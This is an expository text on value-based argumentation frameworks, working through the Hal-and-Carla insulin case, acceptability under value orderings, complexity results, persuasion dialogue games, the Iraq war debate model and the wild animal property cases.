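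In an earlier paper on the same graph, Bench-Capon remarks that E, the only conclusion in both positions, is also the only one of the six arguments enshrined in law. This consensus is limited, because the life-first audience accepts that poverty is no defence to theft but also accepts Christie's argument that a poor man need not pay. E's only attack is on Christie's argument, and for this audience it fails.

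### Why a line of argument can stop

Christie could add D without endangering A under either ordering of life and property, even though D attacks C, which protects A from B. In a Dung framework without values, D would defeat C, so B would survive and defeat A. In the VAF, D defeats C only when life outranks property, and B's attack on A then fails.

The same reasoning works for any argument x with value v. Suppose an argument y with a different value w attacks x, and an argument z with value v attacks y. If v outranks w, y's attack on x fails whether or not z defeats y. If w outranks v, z's attack on y fails, so z cannot affect x in either case.

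This also holds for longer chains of attacks. A remote argument can affect x only if every attack on the path between them succeeds. So each time the value changes on the path back from x, the audience must rank the new value higher. An earlier value can't recur after a change, because it would have to rank above itself.

Bench-Capon uses the term *line of argument* for the part of the graph that can matter to x. The line starts at x and goes back from each argument to its attacker. Neighbouring arguments that share a value form a chain. The line ends when an argument has no attacker, or when the next attacker would bring back a value that the line has already left. A line therefore has at most one chain for each value.

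If no argument in the framework has more than one attacker, and there are no single-valued cycles, the lengths of the chains determine the status of every argument. Numbering in x's own chain starts with the argument that no other member attacks.

- x is objectively acceptable if and only if it has an odd number and every other chain in its line has an even length.
- x is indefensible if and only if it has an even number and every other chain has an even length.
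- x is subjectively acceptable if and only if some other chain has an odd length.

The proof relies on attacks within a chain always succeeding. An audience that accepts a chain's first argument therefore accepts every odd-numbered argument in the chain and rejects every even-numbered one. If the chain has even length, the audience then rejects its last argument, which therefore cannot defeat anything in the chain it attacks. If all the other chains are even, they cannot affect x's own chain under any ordering, so whether x is accepted depends only on its position in that chain.

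Suppose instead that at least one other chain has an odd length, and take the one nearest to x. An audience that ranks x's value first ignores the other chains and judges x by its number alone. Now take an audience that ranks the odd chain's value first, followed by the values of the later chains in order, down to x's. It accepts the last argument of the odd chain, which defeats the first argument of the next chain. This reverses the status of every argument from there to x, so the two audiences disagree about x.

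In Christie's four-argument version, the line for A consists of A followed by a chain of two property arguments, C and B. The line stops there because D would repeat the value of life. The only chain after A's has even length, so A is objectively acceptable. The line for C consists of C followed by D, a chain of odd length, so C is only subjectively acceptable.

A larger example in Bench-Capon's 2002 paper illustrates the theorem with three values. Seven arguments form a ring of attacks that runs through two blue arguments, three red ones and two green ones, then back to the blue. Tracing the attacks back from the first red argument leads through two blue arguments and then two green ones before reaching red again. Both chains have an even number of arguments, so the first and third red arguments are objectively acceptable and the second is indefensible.

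The line for the first blue argument passes through two green arguments and then three red ones, so that argument is only subjectively acceptable. A single ordering out of six rejects it, the one that ranks red above green and green above blue. (The paper gives the ordering as green, red, blue, but under that ordering the attack of red on green fails and the blue argument survives.)

Most VAFs contain an argument with several attackers, and the theorem does not cover these VAFs. It covers the first two versions of the insulin case but not the six-argument graph, where both B and F attack A.

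### Answering each objection on its own terms

It follows from the definitions that an argument x can be acceptable under every ordering only if each of its attackers is itself attacked by an argument with the same value as that attacker. Suppose y attacks x, and consider an audience that ranks y's value first. The attack succeeds because no value outranks y's, so this audience can accept x only if it also accepts an argument that defeats y. That argument must have the same value as y, because attacks on y from lower values fail.

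So an argument can survive every ordering only if, for each attacker, arguments that share its value are enough to reject it. For example, an objection about property needs a reply that would satisfy someone who ranks property above everything else.

The test runs EXTEND on all the arguments with one value, keeping only the attacks among them. Every attack from outside the group fails for an audience that ranks this value first, so EXTEND returns the group's arguments that this audience accepts. If one of these accepted arguments attacks x, then x is not objectively acceptable.

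In the six-argument graph, the property group contains B, C and E, and C attacks B, so C and E survive. The life group contains A, D and F, and F attacks A, so D and F survive. Together, C, D, E and F attack every argument except E, so only E can be objectively acceptable. Its only attacker is A, which F defeats within the life group, so E is objectively acceptable.

The test also shows why A stopped being objectively acceptable. The reply to F was C, the argument that compensation removes the danger to Carla. C promotes property, so a person who ranks life first can ignore it. Suppose we add a seventh argument, that Hal will certainly die without the insulin, whereas Carla only might. This argument promotes life and attacks F. The life-first audience then rejects F and accepts A, B, D and the new argument. The property-first audience accepts A, C, E and the new argument. A is objectively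 acceptable again, and E is not.

*Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2004) already includes that reply in its version of the case, which has four arguments. Two promote life. One is that Hal should not take the insulin because he may endanger Carla, and the other is that he can take it because he will otherwise die, while the threat to her is only potential. The other two promote property. One is that Hal must not take what belongs to Carla, and the other is that he must replace it once the emergency is over.

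The argument that Hal can take the insulin attacks the argument about danger and, for Christie's reason, the argument that he has a duty to replace it. The duty argument attacks the argument about ownership, which attacks the argument that he can take the insulin. Without values, these last three arguments form a cycle, and none of the four arguments can be accepted in Dung's framework. With values, the argument that Hal can take the insulin is accepted whether an audience ranks life or property first. The life-first audience also accepts the ownership argument, although its attack on taking the insulin fails, and the property-first audience also accepts the duty to replace. Neither audience accepts the argument about danger.

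This graph and the six-argument one give different answers to whether Hal may take the insulin, the question most people would ask first. In one graph he may take it under every ordering, and in the other only under the property-first ordering. The difference comes from whether the modeller includes the reply that a certain death outweighs a possible one, not from anyone's ranking.

An argument can pass the test and still be rejected under some ordering. In the ring of seven, the second green argument attacks the first blue one, but the first green argument defeats the second green one, so the blue argument passes. Under one ordering, however, a red argument defeats the first green one, so the first green one no longer defends the blue argument, which is rejected. With only two values, the test is exact for an argument whose attackers all have the other value, because one ordering makes those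 attacks fail and the test covers the other.

Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, prove that when no more than two arguments share a value, an argument x is objectively acceptable if and only if each of its attackers has a different value from x and is accepted by no ordering once we delete every argument with x's value.

One example is a debate about a city development project, with two arguments each about sustainability, economics and traffic. One of the sustainability arguments attacks one of the traffic arguments. The only ordering that accepts the attacker puts traffic first, economics second and sustainability last. The attack fails under this ordering because traffic outranks sustainability, so every ordering accepts the traffic argument. Deleting the traffic arguments before testing the attacker rules out cases like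 this, where an ordering accepts the attacker but its attack fails. A line of argument can stop when a value repeats for the same reason.

### The cost of checking every ordering

The number of complete orderings is the factorial of the number of values, so adding a tenth value multiplies it by ten. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that subjective acceptability is NP-complete and objective acceptability coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case. For subjective acceptability, EXTEND can quickly check whether an argument is accepted under a proposed ordering, but finding such an ordering is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Showing that an argument is objectively acceptable is hard because it means ruling out every counterexample, although any one counterexample is easy to check.

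Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a VAF. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "p is true, or q is false, or r is true", and the question is whether each letter can be set to true or false so that all the conditions hold. This problem is NP-complete. For each letter, Dunne and Bench-Capon add a ring of four arguments with two alternating values, like the ring in the tax section where two audiences accept opposite pairs. Ranking one value higher stands for "true", and ranking the other higher stands for "false".

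Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a target argument, and all of these arguments share one value. Three ring arguments attack each condition, one for each way of meeting it. If the puzzle has a solution, an ordering that encodes the solution and ranks the target's value last accepts the target, because every condition is defeated. If the puzzle has no solution, at least one condition survives under every ordering and defeats the target. A quick method for subjective acceptance would therefore solve the puzzle quickly. The proof for objective acceptance adds one more argument, which has the target's value and is attacked only by the target. Every ordering accepts this argument exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

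Dunne and Bench-Capon also ask which comparison of values an argument depends on. They call a pair of values (v, w) *critical* for an argument if the argument is accepted under some ordering that ranks v above w but under none that ranks w above v. In the six-argument graph, A is accepted only if property ranks above life. Critical pairs could be useful to lawyers, since jurisdictions rank values differently. In general, though, finding them is probably even harder than either of the other two problems.

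According to Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* (2010), both acceptance problems remain computationally hard even when the attacks form a tree and no more than three arguments share a value. Dunne had conjectured that the problems become easy if at most two arguments share a value, or if there are few attacks between arguments with the same value. Kim and colleagues disproved both conjectures with one construction, in which no value has more than two arguments and only one attack joins arguments with the same value.

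They did find some easy classes. In one, each value belongs to at most two arguments, and the arguments split into two groups that attack only each other. Another depends on a graph that links two arguments if one attacks the other or they share a value. When this graph is close enough to a tree, the time needed grows only in proportion to its size.

These hardness results apply to the worst cases, and typical cases may be much easier. Nofal, Dunne and Atkinson, in *Towards Average-Case Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation* (2012), tested a method that starts at the argument in question, traces back through its attackers, and abandons a line of attack when a value reappears in it. The method tries each value in turn as the most important, compares the remaining values only where the result is still open, and stops as soon as two orderings give different results.

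On random frameworks with nine values and nine to 20 arguments, running EXTEND for all 362,880 orderings took about 46 seconds on average. Their method tried about six orderings and took about a tenth of a second. With 15 values and 30 arguments, it needed 83 orderings on average. In the worst case it is no better than trying every ordering, and they suspect that even the computation it needs on average may grow exponentially. Results on random graphs may also not hold for real disputes.

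### What can undo a universal conclusion

Bench-Capon's 2002 paper compares objective acceptance with Perelman's idea of a universal audience, which consists of everyone who understands the reasons and whose agreement is a matter of right rather than fact. According to the paper, such an audience should accept objectively acceptable arguments because no change in the value ordering can overturn them. This holds when the orderings are complete, but an audience may not have a complete ordering.

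For a person who sees the force of both life and property but has not ranked them, every attack succeeds. In Christie's four-argument version, D defeats C, so B survives and defeats A. She therefore rejects A, although she would accept it under either ranking. In the six-argument graph she accepts nothing, not even E.

Confusingly, the 2007 paper by Bench-Capon and colleagues calls this audience, the one with no preferences, the "universal audience". The paper also classifies arguments by the complete orderings compatible with a person's partial one. By this standard the undecided person can accept A, because A is acceptable under both ways of completing her ranking.

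The value labels matter too, as the ring of three arguments in the first section showed. Christie's argument D, that nobody should die for being poor, could promote equality as easily as life. If it promotes equality, the line for A now includes D, which adds a chain of odd length. A is still accepted under five of the six orderings of the three values. The exception ranks equality above property and property above life. For this audience, D defeats C, so nothing protects A from B, and B defeats A.

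The most obvious threat to these conclusions is a new argument. Bench-Capon (2002) notes that someone who dislikes a conclusion can always devise another argument, and that the graph shows where one would be effective. Suppose nothing attacks the new objection. If it has the same value as its target, the target becomes indefensible. If it has a different value, the target remains acceptable only to audiences that rank the target's value above the objection's, so it becomes subjectively rather than objectively acceptable.

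An objection that introduces a new value is especially hard to answer for every audience. Suppose someone objects that Hal entered Carla's home while she was out, and that nobody should enter a home without permission. This is the only argument in the graph that promotes privacy. An audience that ranks privacy first accepts it and rejects A, however strong the arguments from life and property are. To restore A for every audience, Hal's defenders would need a reply that also promotes privacy, such as that Carla had told her neighbours to come in if they needed help.

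F undermines A in the same way without introducing a new value. But in the usual version of the story, Hal checks that Carla has plenty of insulin before he uses hers, so F is factually wrong and nobody has to weigh one life against another.

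## The insulin dispute as a dialogue: separating disagreement over facts from disagreement over values

Carla can find out whether Hal has endangered her by counting the insulin left in her fridge, but she can't settle whether life matters more than property that way. People who argue about a case like this usually mix the two questions as they reply to each other, each trying to convince the other. The graphs in the previous section omit this exchange because they show every argument at once, without recording who made it or whom it was meant to convince. In *Agreeing to Differ*, Bench-Capon turns the graph into a game between a defender, who wants the other player to accept a claim, and a challenger, who resists.

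### The moves

He starts from a game that he and Paul Dunne had designed for Dung's frameworks, where arguments have no values. The defender states a claim, and the challenger tries to show that no admissible set contains it. The game has three moves.

- COUNTER: either player answers the opponent's last argument with one that attacks it.
- BACKUP: the challenger, having run out of replies, returns to an earlier argument of the defender's and attacks it in another way.
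- RETRACT: the defender goes back to his claim and starts again, giving up the combination of arguments he has just tried.

Neither player may introduce an argument that is attacked by one already played. In Bench-Capon's example, two objections, Y and Z, attack a claim X. Both U and V answer Y, only W answers Z, and V and W attack each other. The challenger attacks X with Y, and the defender answers with V. The challenger then returns to X and attacks it with Z. The defender needs W to answer Z but can't play it, because V attacks W. He retracts V, answers Y with U instead, and can then use W against Z. He wins with the position {X, U, W}.

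This win gives the defender the right to hold X, but the challenger need not accept X, since another preferred extension may leave it out. Once arguments have values, each complete ordering of those values gives exactly one position if there are no single-valued cycles. A challenger who may choose the ordering herself and still cannot defeat the claim must therefore accept it, because no ordering gives her a position without it.

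Bench-Capon therefore adds two rules. Once a line of argument has moved from one value to another, neither player may return to the earlier value, because an argument with that value can no longer affect the claim. The challenger also gets a new move, VALUE, for when she would otherwise lose. She declares that one of the attacks in play fails, because she ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. She may do this only if the two values differ and she has not already stated or implied the opposite ranking. (The formal condition mentions only arguments that the defender has put forward, but in Bench-Capon's own example the move protects one of the challenger's.)

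The declaration then binds her. Neither player may use any other attack that fails under the new preference, and the dispute returns to the argument she has just protected. She is also committed to whatever follows from her declarations taken together. If she has already ranked privacy above life and now ranks life above property, she has also ranked privacy above property and cannot reverse that later. The defender cannot declare preferences, because he is trying to persuade her by her ranking and his own is irrelevant.

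### Playing the insulin dispute

The game uses the six-argument graph from the previous section. The defender's claim is A, that Hal may take the insulin. B (Carla's property rights) and F (the danger to her life) attack A, and C (Hal will compensate her) attacks both B and F. D (nobody should die for being poor) attacks C, and E (poverty is no defence to theft) attacks D.

If values are ignored, the challenger wins quickly. She attacks A with B or F, the defender replies with C, and she replies with D. Only E attacks D, and the defender cannot use E because his own claim, A, attacks it.

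With values, the challenger again attacks A with F, and the defender again replies with C, which promotes property. The challenger can no longer use D because it would bring back the value of life. To avoid losing, she plays VALUE and ranks life above property. C's attack on F then fails, and the defender has no other answer to F, so the attempt at persuasion ends.

If she had begun with B, ranking life above property would have made her objection to A fail, because B promotes property and A promotes life. Bench-Capon says that in that case she should go back and attack A with F.

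The defender has failed to persuade her, but he does not have to give up A. If he ranks property first, A is still part of his position. They have at least discovered which comparison of values divides them. Bench-Capon wants the game to allow for this, because a speaker often does not know the listener's ranking in advance.

He concludes that persuasion in this game is possible only if the claim is objectively acceptable, because otherwise the challenger can choose whatever preferences defeat it. This is a very high standard. A listener who honestly ranks property first would accept A, but A still fails against someone who is free to adopt any ranking. The rules do not distinguish that listener from someone who picks a ranking to get the verdict she wants.

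### When each side needs the other's claim

The challenger has less freedom if she has a claim of her own to protect. Suppose the defender holds that Hal has an absolute right to take the insulin, and the challenger holds that he may take it only if he pays. She needs C, which D attacks, and she can save C only by ranking property above life. She can then no longer rank life above property. C defeats F, so F no longer threatens A, and C also defeats B. So she has to grant that Hal may take the insulin.

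The defender is bound in the same way, because the only position on this graph that contains A also contains C. Bench-Capon calls this *mutual persuasion*. The defender also has to give up the "absolute" part of his claim, because no position contains both A and D, the argument that excuses Hal from paying. He ends up with Coleman's starting view that Hal may take the insulin and must pay for it.

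The challenger can still abandon C, rank life first and deny that Hal may take the insulin at all. So the graph shows only that she must accept both claims or reject both. Bench-Capon remarks that speakers often exploit such links by first getting the audience to reveal its values on an uncontroversial issue, then showing that those values commit it to something more debatable. He left the rules of this extended game for later work.

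### Reasons the speaker does not share

A speaker who argues from the listener's ranking of values may have to use reasons he does not find convincing himself. In Christie's four-argument version of the case, which omits E and F, a speaker who ranks life first accepts A, B and D and rejects C, because he thinks Hal owes Carla nothing. To convince someone who ranks property first that Hal may take the insulin, he has to answer B, which he can do only with C, so he must tell her that Hal will pay.

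Bench-Capon thinks that this need not make the speaker insincere, since he believes the conclusion for his own reasons. That defence works better for the conclusion than for the reason he gives, C, which is itself a claim about what Hal owes. A listener who hears him make that claim will probably assume that he would support her in asking for payment. He would not, so she has been misled, even though he believes the conclusion he wants her to reach.

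He can avoid this by saying, "I don't think Hal has to pay, but you do, and if he pays then your objection is answered." John Rawls, in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), called this "reasoning from conjecture" and asked speakers to say openly that they do not assert the premises they are arguing from. The listener then knows that the argument is about her own commitments and can check it on that basis.

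Bench-Capon's defence also assumes that the speaker believes the claim, but the rules don't require this. On the six-argument graph, a defender who ranks life first rejects A. He could still win the game against a challenger who has committed herself to putting property first, by playing C exactly as a sincere defender would. Winning the game can show that a listener ought to accept a claim given her values, but it is no evidence that the speaker accepts it.

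### Persuasion and deliberation

In persuasion, only the listener's ranking of values counts, but when two people have to act together, neither person's ranking takes priority. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call this kind of exchange a *deliberation* and say that one of its purposes is to find a ranking that everyone concerned can accept. In *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue*, Walton, Atkinson and colleagues list six types of dialogue (persuasion, deliberation, negotiation, inquiry, information-seeking and quarrelling) and note that one type can occur inside another.

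Two people can sometimes agree on what to do without ranking their values the same way. In *Agreeing what to do*, Black and Atkinson describe a deliberation between two participants who each keep their own ranking, using the example of colleagues at a conference choosing a restaurant. On her turn, a participant agrees to an option if she finds an acceptable argument for it. Otherwise she proposes an option she could accept or objects to one she could not, and if she has nothing left to say, she moves to close. The dialogue succeeds when both agree to the same option one after the other, and fails when both move to close. One may agree to the Italian restaurant because it is cheap and the other because it is near, and neither has to reveal a ranking.

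Suppose Carla's neighbours want a rule for emergencies like Hal's and are considering Christie's four arguments. Those who rank life first and those who rank property first can immediately agree that he may take the insulin, though for different reasons. They disagree about whether he must pay, because only those who rank property first think he must. To settle that, they need to agree on an ordering of the values, or else vote and run into the problems that Lisowski and colleagues found with combining rankings.

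Black and Atkinson assume, for simplicity, that the participants do not dispute the facts. In the insulin case, that assumption would remove F, the argument most damaging to Hal's case, because F depends on how much insulin Carla has.

### What if Carla has plenty?

In his 2003 paper, Bench-Capon adds argument G, which attacks F by stating that Carla has abundant insulin. The challenger in the game escaped by ranking life above property, and she might now try to escape by ranking life above fact. Bench-Capon does not allow this, because if Carla has plenty, taking some of her insulin does not threaten her life, and insisting that it does is wishful thinking. He therefore treats fact as if it were a value and requires every audience to rank it first.

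G's attack on F then succeeds for everyone. People who rank life above property accept A, B, D and G, while people who rank property above life accept A, C, E and G. Both groups agree that Hal may take the insulin. G also weakens the mutual persuasion described above, because a defender who ranks life first can now defend A without C and no longer has to concede payment. The challenger still has to rank property first to defend C, and this ranking still commits her to A.

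Hal may not know whether Carla has ample insulin. Bench-Capon represents this uncertainty by adding a factual argument, H, that she does not. G and H attack each other, and since both have the value of fact, neither attack can fail. This creates a single-valued cycle, so each value ordering now gives two positions instead of one, depending on which factual argument the audience accepts.

| | G: Carla has plenty | H: Carla does not |
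|---|---|---|
| Life above property | {A, B, D, G} | {B, D, E, F, H} |
| Property above life | {A, C, E, G} | {A, C, E, H} |

The 2003 paper prints the top-right position as {H, F, D, B}, without E, but by its own definitions E belongs there. E's only attacker is A, and F defeats A. E attacks D, but the attack fails for an audience that ranks life first, so that audience can accept both arguments. A preferred extension has to be as large as possible, so it must include E.

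The correction affects how Bench-Capon classifies the arguments. When facts are uncertain, he calls acceptance sceptical if it holds however the facts turn out, and credulous if it depends on one way of settling them. Combining this distinction with the two kinds of acceptability gives four statuses.

| Status | An argument has it if it is accepted... | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Objectively acceptable, sceptically | under every ordering, however the facts turn out | none |
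| Objectively acceptable, credulously | under every ordering, on one view of the facts | A (given G), E (given H) |
| Subjectively acceptable, sceptically | under some ordering, however the facts turn out | B and D (life first); A, C and E (property first) |
| Subjectively acceptable, credulously | under some ordering, on one view of the facts | all of them |

Bench-Capon gives A as his example of the second status. E also has that status once it is restored to the top-right position, but on the opposite assumption. If Carla has plenty of insulin, everyone agrees that Hal may take some, and if she does not, everyone agrees that poverty is no defence to theft. G and H have the second status too, but only because each is accepted once we assume it. F has only the weakest status, because accepting it requires both H and a ranking that puts life first.

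Bench-Capon says that a determined challenger will yield only to arguments with the first status, and there are none here. To resist A, she can choose to believe H and rank life above property. He lets her resolve the factual question however suits her, which fits poorly with his reason for ranking fact first. Someone who believes, because it helps her case, that Carla is short of insulin is also thinking wishfully. The ranking rule does not prevent this, since it only stops her from overriding a fact she has already accepted.

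He recommends settling the factual disputes before trying to persuade anyone about the values. In the usual version of the example, Hal checks Carla's supply first, which settles them by excluding H.

### Questions to ask about a proposed action

To settle the facts first, we need to know which parts of a disagreement are factual, and a graph that shows arguments only as letters doesn't show this. Atkinson and Bench-Capon write each argument in a standard form for reasoning about what to do. The form names the current circumstances, an action, the new circumstances the action would produce, the goal these would achieve, and the value that achieving the goal would promote. For example, Hal has lost his insulin and will soon be in a coma, so he should use Carla's. He will then have insulin in his blood, which will keep him alive, and this promotes the value of life.

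The form extends an earlier one by the philosopher Douglas Walton, which went straight from a goal to an action that achieves it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon point out that Walton's version gives no reason to prefer one way of reaching a goal over another. Adding the value supplies a reason, and people can weigh that value differently.

An argument of this kind creates only a presumption in favour of the action, which holds until someone raises a question that its proponent cannot answer. The seventeen *critical questions* from the section on the tax debate are challenges of this sort, and we can group them by what the parties would have to settle to answer them.

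| What is in dispute | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Is the situation as described? Could it be? Is the action possible? |
| Consequences | Will the action produce the new situation? Will it achieve the goal? Is that situation possible? Can anyone achieve that goal? Could other people's actions change the result? Would a different action have the same consequences? Would a different action achieve the same goal? |
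| Values promoted | Does achieving the goal promote the stated value? Does a side effect work against that same value? Would another action promote it? Does this action also promote some other value? |
| Value ranking | Does a side effect work against a different value? Does the action rule out another that would promote a different value? Is the stated value a legitimate one? |

The first two questions in the last row are partly factual. Someone who says that speed cameras invade privacy is claiming that the cameras have a certain effect, that this effect harms privacy, and that the harm outweighs the benefit. Only the last claim is about ranking. The question about legitimacy belongs in the same row because a person who rejects a value gives it no place in her ordering.

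### Finding where two people differ

The groups suggest a procedure for locating a disagreement.

1. Write out each person's argument in the standard form, and check with each of them that it is what they meant.
2. Compare the circumstances. If the two differ, record both versions and ask what evidence would settle the matter.
3. Do the same for the consequences, including what other people are likely to do.
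4. Ask whether both agree that the result would promote the stated value, and what it would do to any other value either of them has mentioned.
5. Ask each person what she would conclude if the other were right about everything in steps 2 to 4. If they still reach different conclusions, find an attack that succeeds for one and fails for the other. The values of the two arguments are the ones they rank differently.

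Step 5 matters because people's verdicts on whether Hal may use the insulin do not reveal why they disagree. Only one of the four positions leaves A out, so on this graph someone who denies that Hal may use the insulin must believe that Carla is short of it and rank life first. Someone who accepts A might also rank life first but think that Carla has plenty, agree that she is short but rank property first, or differ on both points. Asking each person to suppose that the other is right about Carla's supply separates these cases. People who disagree about C, the argument that Hal should pay, must rank life and property differently, because each ranking gives the same answer on C however much insulin Carla has.

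Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow this order in a larger example about reducing road deaths in the UK. The government can install speed cameras, educate drivers or do nothing, and the values are life, compliance with the law, the public budget and freedom, which includes privacy. They begin with two factual questions, whether cameras will make drivers slow down and whether slower driving will reduce deaths. If both answers are yes, a government that ranks budget first, then life, freedom and compliance, installs cameras to save lives. It rejects education as too expensive and accepts the loss of privacy as a necessary evil.

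If drivers will ignore the cameras, the same ranking still favours installing them, but now because they help the budget. A change of factual assumption has left the policy alone and replaced the reason for it. Keeping the original assumptions and ranking freedom above life changes the policy, and the government does nothing. (Atkinson and Bench-Capon add that it would choose education if it ranked freedom first, then budget, life and compliance. By their own definitions the budget's objection to education then succeeds, so life would have to rank above budget for education to win.)

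### PARMENIDES and the case for invading Iraq

In the early 2000s the Liverpool researchers tried to present this form of argument to the public. *PARMENIDES* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) describes a website that presented a government's justification for an action and asked visitors where they disagreed. An earlier program had let people choose among all the possible objections, which the researchers counted as 15 types with 34 variants. Casual users found choosing the right objection almost as hard as phrasing it themselves. The website instead led everyone through a fixed sequence of screens covering six types of objection.

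Visitors first said whether they accepted the values behind the policy, and anyone who rejected all of them left the debate for lack of common ground. The rest then said whether they thought the policy would promote those values, whether it would have the expected consequences, whether another action would achieve them, and finally whether the description of the current situation was true. Because of this order, visitors had to say whether invading Iraq would remove its weapons of mass destruction before they could say that it had none, so Atkinson and colleagues added a "Not applicable" option.

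The six objections also leave out most questions about how values rank. During the critique, a visitor could reject a value but could not accept the value and say that another mattered more. She could express that only by building an alternative proposal at the end.

*Persuasive Political Argument*, by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, uses the 2003 debate over whether the UK should go to war as its test case. It splits the government's case into two arguments. The first was that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and would not disarm voluntarily, so invading would remove a threat and promote world security. The second was that he ran an oppressive regime, so deposing him would bring democracy and promote human rights. Seven imagined participants, with names such as Tony, Robin and Jacques, support or oppose the invasion. The researchers assigned the participants' beliefs, so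 the model reconstructs the debate and is not a survey of opinion.

- *Circumstances.* Robin denies that Iraq has the weapons. This affects only the argument about the threat, since nobody in the model denies that the regime is oppressive.
- *Consequences.* Jacques doubts that an invasion would bring democracy. Opponents propose waiting for a second UN resolution, and supporters reply that waiting would neither remove the weapons nor depose Saddam.
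- *Values promoted.* Michael objects that casualties would themselves damage human rights. Colin and Tony deny it.
- *Value ranking.* Michael objects that war costs lives and damages relations between countries. Supporters answer that world security matters more than either, and that human rights matter more than respect for life in this case.

Robin and Michael both oppose the war and would answer a poll on the invasion the same way, but different things would change their minds. Proof that the weapons existed would remove Robin's main objection to the argument about the threat. It would not affect Michael's objection about lives, which depends on how he ranks life against security.

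### Contested probabilities

The procedure assumes that people either believe a factual claim or don't. Hal's neighbours might agree that there is a one in ten chance Carla will run out of insulin before she can replace what he took. One neighbour thinks Hal should take the insulin, since he will certainly die otherwise. Another thinks nobody may impose a one in ten risk of death on someone without asking them. They agree on the circumstances and the consequences, and both are defending life, so their disagreement is not about how to rank life and property.

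A VAF cannot represent this dispute as a difference between audiences while A and F share a value. F defeats A for every audience unless the modeller adds the reply that a certain death outweighs a possible one, and that reply defeats F for every audience. Either way, the modeller has settled the neighbours' dispute for them. If she instead gives the arguments different values, such as rescue and not imposing risks, the neighbours disagree about how to rank those values, but A is no longer acceptable under every ranking.

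Treating the judgment about risk as a fact would be worse. "The danger to Carla is serious" is partly a value judgment, though it sounds factual, because how likely a death must be before we call the danger serious depends partly on what is at stake on each side. If the modeller labels this argument as fact, it outranks every value for every audience, and people who disagree with it appear to be denying a fact.

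The Iraq model has the same limitation. Each participant believes a proposition, disbelieves it or leaves it unknown. Colin, who supports the war, and Michael and Jacques, who oppose it, all have "unknown" for the weapons. Someone who thought the weapons 90 percent likely without quite believing in them would also be recorded as "unknown", and so would someone who thought them 10 percent likely. Much of the later argument concerned this difference in confidence. The essay *Justifying the War in Iraq* argues that the available evidence did not warrant the Bush administration's confident public claims before the invasion that Iraq had the weapons. The critical questions don't cover this criticism, because they concern whether the circumstances are true, and the criticism would have stood even if soldiers had found weapons.

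It also helps to ask both people, for each disputed fact, how likely it is and, separately, how likely it would have to be to justify the action. If they differ on the first number, they disagree about the evidence. If they differ only on the second, more evidence will lead them to agree on the action only if it moves their shared estimate above both thresholds or below both.

### Whether an action promotes a value at all

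Colin and Tony's answer to Michael about human rights is harder to classify. According to Atkinson and colleagues, they deny that casualties damage human rights, because casualties may be a necessary evil in bringing about democracy. But people who call something a necessary evil usually concede that it is an evil and claim that it is worth accepting. Their answer therefore looks like weighing human rights against democracy, although the model treats it as a denial that human rights are affected.

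This follows from the rule for defeats. Michael's objection and the argument for invasion both concern human rights, so no ordering of values can make his objection fail. The supporters can keep their argument only by attacking the objection, which means denying what it claims. When Michael raises the same deaths as a matter of respect for life, the supporters can reply that human rights matter more. So whether the dispute is about what promotes a value or about how values rank depends on which value the modeller assigns to the argument about the deaths.

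Some disputes about whether an action promotes a value are disputes over what the value means, which Perelman had in mind, rather than how much it matters. For example, one person may think that a foreign army cannot promote human rights by imposing a government, because choosing a government is one of those rights. Suppose the modeller adds two claims, that the invasion would promote human rights and that it would not, as arguments that attack each other. Whether she labels both as fact or both as human rights, they form a single-valued cycle, like the one between G and H. An audience can then have two positions even after it has ranked every value.

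Asking both people to describe the expected result without naming the value can help. They would say roughly how many people would die, who could vote afterwards, and whether the police could still arrest critics. If their descriptions differ, they disagree about consequences and can look for evidence. If the descriptions match and they still dispute whether the result promotes human rights, neither evidence nor a ranking that treats human rights as one value will settle the dispute. They would have to divide human rights into the things they care about, such as staying alive and choosing a government, and say which comes first.

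## The wild animal cases: inferring a value ordering from past judgments

The procedure for locating a disagreement relies on asking people how they rank their values. Nobody can ask the judges who decided a case two hundred years ago, but their decisions may show which values they ranked highest. Researchers in AI and law have used three old cases about hunting and fishing to test ways of inferring such a ranking.

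- *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707). Keeble owned a pond, where he lured wild ducks with decoys and shot them for sale. Hickeringill, whose land adjoined his, fired guns out of malice to scare the ducks away. The court found for Keeble.
- *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805). Post was hunting a fox with hounds on open land when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson.
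- *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844). Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net in open water when Hitchens went through the gap, spread his own net and caught the trapped fish. The court found for Hitchens.

In all three cases the plaintiff was pursuing wild animals he had not yet caught and sued the person who interfered, but only Keeble won.

### Choosing by purpose

Early programs for reasoning with legal cases, such as HYPO, compared cases by their *factors*, features that favour one side. They could find the precedent most like a new case and list the differences, but they could not determine which differences mattered. Young, like Keeble, was earning a living, but like Post he was not on his own land, so counting resemblances does not settle which precedent to follow.

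In a 1993 paper, Donald Berman and Carole Hafner proposed that when precedents leave a case open, the court should ask which social purposes a decision for each side would serve, and prefer the side whose purposes better fit society's prevailing values. *The Value of Values* (Atkinson and Wyner, 2013) lists some purposes that Berman and Hafner found in the wild animal cases: protecting property owners, protecting free enterprise and competition, and respecting the powers of the legislature.

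A court that follows this proposal still needs to know how society ranks the purposes. In *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, Bench-Capon and Sartor infer this ranking from the precedents.

### From a decision to a preference

Their method starts from a table of factors. Each factor favours one side because deciding for that side would promote a certain value.

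| Factor | Favours | Value promoted | Present in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal | defendant | less litigation | all three cases |
| Plaintiff was earning his living | plaintiff | productivity | Keeble, Young |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | plaintiff | property | Keeble |
| Defendant was earning his living | defendant | productivity | Young |

The first factor promotes less litigation because a clear rule that hunters own only what they have caught gives them less to sue about.

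1. Describe each case as the set of factors present in it.
2. Turn each factor into a rule that says to decide for the side it favours. Factors that favour the same side can also form a joint rule, which promotes all of their values.
3. Find a precedent in which two rules pointed in opposite directions. The winning side's rule outranks the other, so the values it promotes outrank the values that the losing rule promotes.
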